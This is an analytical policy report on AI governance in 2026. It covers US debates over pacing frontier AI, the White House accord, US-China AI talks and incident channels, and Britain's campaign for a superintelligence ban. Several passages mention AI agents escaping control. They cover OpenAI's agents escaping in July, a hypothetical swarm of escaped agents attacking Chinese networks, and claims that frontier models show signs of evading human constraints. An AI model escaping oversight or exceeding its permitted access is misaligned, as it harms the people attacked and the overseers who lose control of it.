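David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, had been attacking Anthropic since at least August. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. He said models would have to wait for approval, and China would not accept the same constraints. *Fortune* replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a fair reply to the claim that regulation would hold back the whole sector, but it doesn't address his point about China, since a slow approval process could help a foreign competitor even if the American industry stayed profitable.

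After the September essay, Sacks wrote that Amodei's call smacked of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Here, that would mean leading companies asking for rules that newer rivals can't afford to follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made the same charge, saying that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

This argument has some merit. Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation and is no ally of Sacks, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The essay calling for the slowdown promises developers extra time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all the companies slowed by the same amount, the leader would stay in front.

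But the charge explains less than Sacks suggests. OpenAI and xAI had more to lose than Anthropic from locking in the companies' current ranking, yet their chief executives agreed with Amodei. The rules would also restrict frontier companies most. They would barely affect a start-up training much smaller models, although it could suffer if legislators later extended them to everyone.

Trump and Sacks also contradicted each other. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks thought they wanted regulation because it would protect them. A rule could ruin some companies and protect others, but neither man said which companies he meant.

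Sacks's better argument was that nobody was stopping the companies from slowing down. He wrote that he would support companies that did so because their unreleased models frightened them, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that they were really worried about liability, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could expose them to enormous lawsuits.

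He is right that a company may slow down on its own. By Zvi's account, Altman said in the summer that OpenAI had at least partly halted work so that it could fix its models' behaviour. Anthropic's warnings would have been more convincing if it had announced a slower schedule in September along with the evaluators.

However, Amodei wanted the companies to slow down together, which competition law may forbid, so they might well need permission. Liability is not a good substitute for such an agreement. It gives companies a reason to be careful, but a court can only make them pay after the harm has happened, and can't collect more than they own.

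People suspicious of the companies also attacked the request for a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models could also discuss prices or how to keep out newcomers. The government could reduce that danger by limiting what the companies may discuss and having officials attend.

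Karpf agreed with Amodei that competition for customers encourages recklessness, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, which became White House policy two weeks later.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had indicated that he agreed with Amodei. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing". Trump compared the one-page text to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to Basu, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

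The accord's title is misleading because, the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The accord is therefore about advanced AI in general and is unrelated to banning the superhuman systems that the Sanders-Casar bill covers.

Trump's tone had changed. Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, he had endorsed outside auditing, which resembles Amodei's first step. He had also agreed on an incident hotline with China at his September summit with President Xi Jinping. But he had not changed his position on slowing AI development, and on the day of the accord he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. OpenAI launched products the same day that were meant to make AI more capable and independent.

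The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

### October to December

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI but did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies.

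In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would pace frontier AI development and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". It would also require companies to assess their models' risks, accept tests and audits, and let in embedded evaluators, who had already started work at Anthropic. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build it first and developers can make it safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

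The speed limits on development would be binding, which puts Amodei surprisingly close to Representative Casar, who wants to ban recursive self-improvement. The word "full" means their positions could still differ a lot, since Casar may also want to stop some research in which people still take part.

The White House has not adopted speed limits. In its latest step, on 3 December, it published deadlines for the September promises after Clayton's task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

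A company could meet all of these deadlines while training its next model faster than its last. The standards might delay some releases if an auditor found that a model fell short and the company chose to wait. But the commitments remain voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

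## China's position and the dialogue agreed with the United States

The Chinese government wants AI to stay under human control and has agreed to discuss its risks with the United States. It doesn't endorse a pause on frontier AI, a ban on superintelligence or a compute cap in its main official texts. In September 2026 the two countries set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree to any limits on development.

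### What Beijing has endorsed

*China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), by CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, traces official policy to two documents. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 set out principles such as fairness and respect for each country's path of development. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 focuses on capacity building, technical exchange and standards. The institute adds that AI governance should not become a tool of "technological containment", presumably a reference to American chip controls.

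To improve safety, the Action Plan proposes risk assessments, testing and the sharing of information about threats. But it urges countries to build computing power and data centres faster, which would be hard to combine with a compute cap. Wang and Jiang, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, complain that a few countries and companies hold most of the advantages in computing power, data and models, while developing countries lack infrastructure and face high costs. A cap on the largest training runs might narrow that gap, but China would prefer to narrow it by expanding everyone else's computing power.

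Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the conference where China released the plan, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Li presented it as a way to coordinate countries' rules and share the technology more widely. Such a body could host treaty talks, but Li did not propose giving it the power to stop anyone from training a model.

Xi's own remarks are closer to what campaigners want. In Washington in September 2026, he said that the development of AI should be "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He repeated the idea to President Trump in Shenzhen in November. The 2023 initiative had already asked developers to keep AI under human control. The phrase could justify a ban on any system that nobody knows how to control, or only a rule that every system must have an off switch.

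On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The life cycle includes training, so the standards could eventually restrict frontier development. That would be a big change from China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which bind companies that offer services to the public but exempt models that a developer keeps in-house.

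The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

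The Action Plan includes neither a pause nor a compute ceiling, and neither appears in the published accounts of Xi's remarks, the planning agency's promise or the Qiushi essay.

### How much authority each text carries

The strongest warning is in one of the least binding texts, so it is easy to overstate how worried the Chinese state is.

| Text | Who issued it | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Government regulators | Binding on companies that serve the public |
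| Remarks on human control, September and November 2026 | Xi Jinping | Guides officials throughout the party and state, but gives developers no specific duty |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Chinese government | Official proposal to other countries; binds nobody |
| Promise of faster legislation, November 2026 | Planning agency | Statement of government plans; somebody still has to write and pass the laws |
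| Essay on AI governance, November 2026 | Qiushi | Shows what the party is willing to have discussed; not a decision |

Qiushi belongs to the party's Central Committee, and its editors probably wouldn't print a warning about human survival if the leadership found the idea unacceptable. The essay is therefore much better evidence of official thinking than a professor's newspaper column. It may also prepare officials for a change of policy. But the party prints many essays that lead to no law, and the planning agency's promise that month included no instruction for Chinese developers to slow down.

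### Chinese scientists who have backed limits

Some of China's most senior computer scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. He also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, including his Tsinghua colleagues Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan. They argued that governments must be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable models if worrying abilities appear. Xue has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance, which puts him closer to policymakers than most signatories of open letters.

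Yao and Zhang also met Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, a limit much like the one Representative Casar now wants in American law. The Chinese company Z.ai later joined the looser Global Call for AI Red Lines.

Former Chinese officials have shown less support. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who often speaks on AI, has argued for cooperating with the United States on safety, a much weaker measure than the prohibition that Mike Mullen and Susan Rice endorsed.

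These scientists' signatures make it hard to dismiss fear of superintelligence as a Western preoccupation or a Chinese scheme. Trump has suggested that the push for a slowdown is such a scheme. But the scientists signed as individuals, and their signatures are a poor guide to what Xi would agree to. There is also no usable polling on whether the Chinese public would back them.

### The September summit

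Xi made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The Americans wanted a way to exchange warnings about AI. Officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns at preparatory talks in New York, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Trump did not want much more than such a channel, and said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

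The Chinese government's aims were broader and vaguer. After the summit, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo called for the United Nations to be the main channel and described talks with Washington as integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Beijing seems to have valued the AI talks partly as a way to keep relations calm. It also has more allies at the UN, where developing countries may welcome its offers of technology.

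The Chinese and US leaders set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists both alongside tariff cuts, Iran's nuclear programme and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo.

The two governments published slightly different versions of the agreement, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, which the Chinese text doesn't support. The difference is mostly one of wording, because Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

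China's commerce ministry had already counted an exchange during the New York talks as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It took place during the two countries' regular trade consultations. Trade officials can bargain over chips and tariffs, which China would probably want to include in any deal on limits, but they are less obviously suited to judging whether a model is dangerous.

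The published outcomes did not include a pause, a compute cap, a common safety standard or a way for either country to check what the other was training. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify for the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concluded that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

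Even a basic channel could be valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But a government can only report an incident it knows about, and OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' escape in July, so a warning might come too late. The channel also doesn't make escapes less likely.

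Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The September agreement fits her description, since each side got some protection against the other's accidents without giving up any of its own AI development.

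### What happened in November

China's state media prepared readers for a more detailed second round. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), from a state-media account known in English as Yuyuan Tantian, said that people involved in the talks on the Chinese side had found September too rushed and planned to take up specific issues in November. It expected three topics:

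- a shared way of classifying AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail
- a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI governance

The account also proposed consequences for a government that failed to report an incident. That goes further than anything the two leaders had announced, but it covers only reporting and would not restrict what developers train. A state-media account can make such a proposal without committing Chinese negotiators to it.

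Bessent described the American agenda in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan involved no commitment to slow AI development. The American and Chinese agendas overlapped enough for a useful technical meeting, since officials who agree on which test results are dangerous will find it easier to agree on when to issue a warning.

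It isn't clear whether the AI talks due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they were still to come and that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no separate AI session. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin published a column by Gilad Abiri with a caption that still described the next round as scheduled for that month. If officials held the talks in the last week of November, neither government seems to have publicised a result.

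The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against its safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most specific reported result concerns military AI. Bessent said after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi had made a narrower agreement with President Biden in November 2024, that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The new commitment would cover more weapons, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not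 mention it, and Bessent did not describe a way to check compliance. It would also restrict only how armed forces use AI, so companies in either country could still build superintelligence without violating it.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua reports no such agreement, and Bessent didn't describe one in the remarks AsiaOne reported, so the claim needs better evidence.

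Abiri thinks the dialogue should move on to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because incident reports only help after something has gone wrong. That would be a sensible next step, and it is close to what Bessent proposed to discuss. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether China would accept limits

One interpretation is that China would discuss mutual limits if the United States did. Xi has raised human control of AI at two summits in a row, the party's journal has warned about human survival, and state media have called for binding rules on reporting. Trump was the one who objected to global rules in Shenzhen. China's behavior could fit a government that fears losing control of AI but doesn't want to fall further behind by stopping alone.

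The other interpretation is that talk of safety helps China's diplomacy while its companies build AI as fast as chip controls allow. On this view, China gives up nothing by talking about human control, and doing so makes the United States look reckless and appeals to countries that want a say in AI governance. It also supports China's case against chip controls, because China can present a request for more Nvidia processors as a call for cooperation. Chinese leaders have talked about human control since 2023, and in the Action Plan they have issued since then, they call for more computing power.

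The chip evidence is ambiguous. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. But Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. If he is right, Beijing is willing to give up some speed now to become independent later. That wouldn't suggest that it is worried about superintelligence, but it would mean that China isn't quite racing at full speed.

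China's interests would also depend on the kind of limit. A pause would freeze the American lead, so Beijing would accept one only if it feared the technology more than staying behind. A compute cap could suit China better, because its developers could catch up if they had enough chips to train at the cap. US chip controls already limit only China's computing power, and Xi would presumably want Washington to relax them in return for any joint cap. Bannon and many others in Washington would reject that trade.

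The best evidence of China's sincerity would be a concession that required it to give up something valuable. Letting foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centres would be very strong evidence, since they might learn a good deal about its military and industrial capacity. An official offer to accept a specific limit if the United States did the same would be weaker evidence but still useful, because the United States could test the offer by accepting it. China could also act domestically by extending the planned legislation to models that companies train and use internally, or by holding back a leading Chinese model on safety grounds. Using the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure at a Chinese lab would at least show that it took the risk of accidents seriously.

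If China kept calling for human control but refused inspections even after the United States offered to accept them too, it would be reasonable to conclude that its calls were mostly diplomatic. For now, the view that China is using safety for diplomacy explains its record slightly better, because China has not accepted any limit that would significantly slow its AI development. But the United States hasn't offered to accept such a limit either, so nobody has tested whether China would agree to one.

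## Britain: parliamentarians for binding limits and the government's answer

The British government, like China's, wants AI to stay under human control but has not endorsed a pause, a ban on superintelligence or a compute cap. By May 2026, 125 British legislators had called for binding rules on the most powerful AI, and in September more than 70 members of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence. Burnham has instead proposed international principles, which he wants other countries to agree to before Britain passes its own law.

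### What supporters signed

Since late 2024, ControlAI, the nonprofit that commissioned the British polls on a ban, has been asking legislators to support its four-sentence *Campaign Statement*. The statement opens with the warning by scientists and AI executives that AI could cause human extinction. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". The last sentence urges Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

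Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). Labour MPs who sign are therefore asking their own government to keep that promise, which is fairly safe for a backbencher.

The statement contains no call for a pause, ban or compute cap. A supporter could consistently vote for compulsory safety tests and still let companies train models of any size. The first sentence is the riskier part for a politician. MPs and their staff told ControlAI at the start that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". A signature is therefore good evidence that a legislator takes the danger seriously, but little evidence of which limits they would support.

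### How ControlAI recruited them

The campaign began with no contacts in Parliament and relied on cold outreach. García Martínez, a ControlAI adviser who led the briefings, describes the work in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Of 140 first briefings up to February 2026, 42 per cent were for MPs, 35 per cent for members of the House of Lords and 22 per cent for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. A typical briefing lasted 45 minutes.

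About one briefing in three produced a supporter in the first months, according to García Martínez's earlier post, *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*. The rate later rose to nearly one in two. Recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 signatures, because supporters introduced colleagues and MPs could see that people they trusted had already signed.

In December 2025, Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that ControlAI had more than 100 supporters. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Fortune (2026) still put the total at "more than 125" on 30 July, so growth seems to have slowed over the summer.

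ControlAI's list from May 2026 names 44 MPs. Sorted by the party they stood for in 2024, they look like this:

| Party | MPs on the list | MPs elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 3 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 |

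The campaign is cross-party, as ControlAI advertises, but support varies widely between parties. Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 signed, but hardly any Conservatives or Liberal Democrats did. The 44 MPs who signed make up about 7 per cent of the House of Commons. Conservatives are much better represented among the peers, who don't have to worry about reselection or how party whips might affect their careers.

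Several supporters have held relevant government posts. Des Browne was a Labour defence secretary, and John Whittingdale ran the culture department, which used to be responsible for digital policy. Viscount Camrose's support is perhaps the most telling, since he used to speak for the government on this subject as the Conservative minister for AI. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith as leaders of the campaign.

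### From regulation to a ban

After legislators had signed, ControlAI began to argue for prohibiting superintelligence "in the foreseeable future", and some signatories raised the case in Parliament. MPs debated AI safety in December 2025. Westminster Brief quoted one speaker who feared that if Parliament regulated too late, "we will not have a chance to get it back under control".

On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence, at the request of the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath. According to the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, Hunt's model was the 1980s committee on embryo research chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The committee proposed a ban on growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, which Parliament made law. The precedent is attractive because the limit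 held while research within it flourished. A similar limit would be harder to apply to AI, because nobody has a way to tell how close a model is to superintelligence that is as simple as counting days.

Then in March, Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Its 11 co-sponsors came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. The government still intends to pass the bill, but the change it announced in November was a promise to review whether the bill should cover government services.

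On 8 September Sobel went further and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI wrote it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The group's draft from May, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Under the draft, developing one could lead to life imprisonment, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

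Under the draft, the government would monitor compute without capping it. Large suppliers would have to record who used their chips, how much they used and, where known, for what purpose. The draft limits development through two other provisions. One bans "automated AI research and development", in which AI systems do a substantial part of the research without a person approving each stage. The other requires developers to take precautions against material improvements in dangerous skills, such as hacking and manipulating people.

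These provisions would probably stop frontier development in Britain well short of superintelligence, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too. A minister could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. But the draft applies only where a substantial part of the work happens in Britain. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have a strong reason to move its research to California, and OpenAI could carry on. ControlAI's answer is a clause that obliges the government to seek a worldwide ban.

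Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham asking him to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The signatories include Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

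This letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the campaign statement is. It also shows that ControlAI did not lose most of its supporters by asking for a ban, since 93 members at Westminster had signed the milder statement.

The government replied that it did not support the bill and that a ban was not the right approach. The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November. It has not become law, and Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members very rarely do, because Parliament gives them little time.

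### Burnham's first months

Burnham became prime minister in the week of 23 July, as news of the OpenAI agents' escape was spreading (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). On 4 September the House of Commons science committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, to ask about the escape. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the committee also congratulated Narayan on a role that now includes attending Cabinet.

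Later in September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could threaten the human species within ten years. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

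Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that by 22 September Burnham was planning to seek a global AI agreement through the G20 and was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Ministers had not settled what the agreement should contain. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

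### The Manchester Compact

Burnham gave his fullest answer on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office published the main points as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which Burnham warns of a "dangerous tipping point" and asks nations to accept one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

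He wants the G20 to turn this principle into a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails.

| Guardrail | Would it limit development? |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Possibly, if developers had to show this before training a model |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | No |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Only if a failed check stopped the work |
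| AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it | It could restrict who uses a model, but not training |

The day before Burnham spoke, the heads of the AI Security Institute wrote to him that nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers want, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both passages. If the institute is right, no frontier developer can fully meet the first guardrail today, and a government that enforced it literally would have to halt developers' work.

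Burnham has not proposed that. The published plan contains no pause, prohibition or compute cap, and no penalty for a developer who loses control of a model. It also does not specify what should happen at the tipping point he describes. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, also from 30 November, explains that people still set research priorities at AI companies, but that AI could eventually do all the work of building its successor. Banning that would be a real limit on development, but Burnham's principle is as open to interpretation as Xi's.

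The institute may give more detail in its proposed international standards, which are due before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the institute's help with testing.

### Why the principles come before a law

A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham has since indicated that international agreement should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That will delay Labour's manifesto promise, which is now more than two years old.

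There is a reasonable case for this order. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British law would barely affect them, and British companies would be at less of a disadvantage if other countries had already accepted the same rules.

But the argument is much stronger against a ban than against the regulation Labour promised. The EU didn't wait for a global deal before requiring companies to evaluate their models and report serious incidents. A similar British law could also require developers to give the AI Security Institute access to their models. The institute now depends on developers' goodwill, which it can't always count on if the report about Anthropic is correct.

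A binding limit would also be hard to win at the G20. Its members decide by consensus, and their declarations have no legal force, so Britain would still need legislation to make any part of the compact compulsory. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs support from the United States and China. China could easily accept the core principle, since President Xi has been using almost the same words. President Trump is the bigger problem because he opposed global rules in Shenzhen less than two weeks before Burnham spoke. He might still agree to the second and third guardrails, which resemble what American companies have already promised him.

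### Legislators in other countries

ControlAI has tried to repeat its British campaign abroad. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Witnesses included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the researcher David Krueger. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the organisation's work with prompting the hearings.

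The group makes stronger demands in these newer campaigns. In Germany, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, while the British version calls only for regulation. The German page says that Canada should negotiate this regime, apparently because somebody reused the Canadian text. The page names one supporter, Matthias Mieves. In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress by May.

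ControlAI's campaign has clearly had its biggest success in Britain, although it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the country and how much to the campaign's head start and easier request there. The success is also limited to signatures. In September the Canadian prime minister and the German chancellor both signed the Finnish president's call for mandatory testing of frontier models, but nobody signed for Britain. If ControlAI's signatures drove government policy, one would expect Britain to have signed and Canada and Germany not to have.

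### Did the campaign move the government?

The timing suggests that ControlAI may have had some influence. Its staff had briefed the prime minister's office and given it a draft bill by May 2026, before the summer's incidents. The letter of 11 September asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and within 11 days he was planning to do so.

However, Burnham could have taken the idea from someone else during those 11 days. Dario Amodei published his call for democratic governments to coordinate on AI the day after the letter, and other company insiders were warning of extinction. Britain was also about to chair the G20, which may have been enough to suggest the idea.

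Incidents and warnings probably did more than ControlAI's campaign to change the government's position. ControlAI gathered 125 signatures over about a year and a half without obtaining the regulation its statement asked for. The government's language changed after OpenAI's agents escaped and Anthropic's researchers raised the alarm. The November statement came after a weekend when Burnham spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis and received the institute's letter. It also came days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham suspected AI tools had enabled. His office said his warning about the tipping point came from talking to the institute and the heads of the labs. García Martínez also credits outside events, including deepfakes and the visible pace of AI, with making legislators more receptive.

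Companies have had far more access to ministers, too. Lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI and so has a reason to portray it as the underdog, but the count comes from government disclosures. Lgonza also compares the campaign with Friends of the Earth's push for a climate law, which won the signatures of 64 per cent of MPs and led to an act within three and a half years. ControlAI recruited its supporters quickly, but they make up only 7 per cent of MPs, too few to put the same pressure on a prime minister.

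The campaign probably mattered more inside Parliament. When the incidents happened, dozens of members already knew the arguments, and Sobel had a bill ready to introduce. That may be why Burnham faced demands for a ban, not just an inquiry. But so far he has adopted the parts of their programme that company executives and his own experts also wanted. It would be much stronger evidence of ControlAI's influence if he accepted the shutdown powers in Sobel's amendment or asked the G20 for a treaty against superintelligence.

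## The European Union, the United Nations and other governments

The European Union and many other governments want AI to stay under human control, and more than a dozen of them want developers to face compulsory testing. None of the official statements described below, from the EU and more than 20 countries, endorses a pause on frontier AI, a ban on superintelligence or a compute cap. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, came closer than any other official to asking for a slowdown, but he has no power to impose one.

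### The speeches at the UN in September 2026

World leaders began the UN General Assembly's annual debate on 22 September, ten days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress. In *Statement*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) described world leaders as calling that week to rein in a "superintelligence race", but most of the reported speeches were milder.

Guterres used his farewell address to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Aguirre. The phrase could mean a slowdown, or fast development with better safety checks. His more specific proposal was an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reported that he had already named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and inequality.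 But Guterres was speaking for the UN as an organisation, and its member governments do not have to follow his recommendations.

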